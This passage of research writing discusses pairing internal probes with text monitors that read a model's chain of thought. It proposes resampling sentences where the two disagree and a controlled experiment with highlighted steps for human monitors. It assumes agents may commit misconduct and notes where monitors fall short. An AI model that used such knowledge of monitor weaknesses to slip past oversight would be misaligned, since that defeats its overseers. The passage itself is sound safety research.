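A probe can help with monitoring even if it isn't reliable enough to use alone. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful if responding to a flag takes little effort, for example by having the model try again. They also propose checking whether methods that examine a model's internals pick out the same words that a text monitor rates as important. Pachocki also sees value in combining the two kinds of monitoring.

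Disagreement between a text monitor and the probe could be especially useful for deciding which sentences to resample. If the monitor attributes a decision to a stated reason but the probe gives that sentence a low score, an investigator has grounds to resample it before accepting the explanation. If the probe gives a high score to a line that looks trivial, resampling can show whether the line matters or the probe has responded to its wording.

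Combining the probe with a monitor that reads the chain helps more if the two make different mistakes. If the probe mostly detects new calculations, which a good reader can also spot, it will add little. To measure the benefit, researchers could give two groups of monitors the same agent chains and the same reading time, but highlight the steps the probe scores as most important for only one group. Both groups would look for the misconduct and the step that led to it, and resampling would be used to identify the correct step. A third group with randomly highlighted steps would show whether any benefit came from the probe or just from having fewer sentences to focus on.
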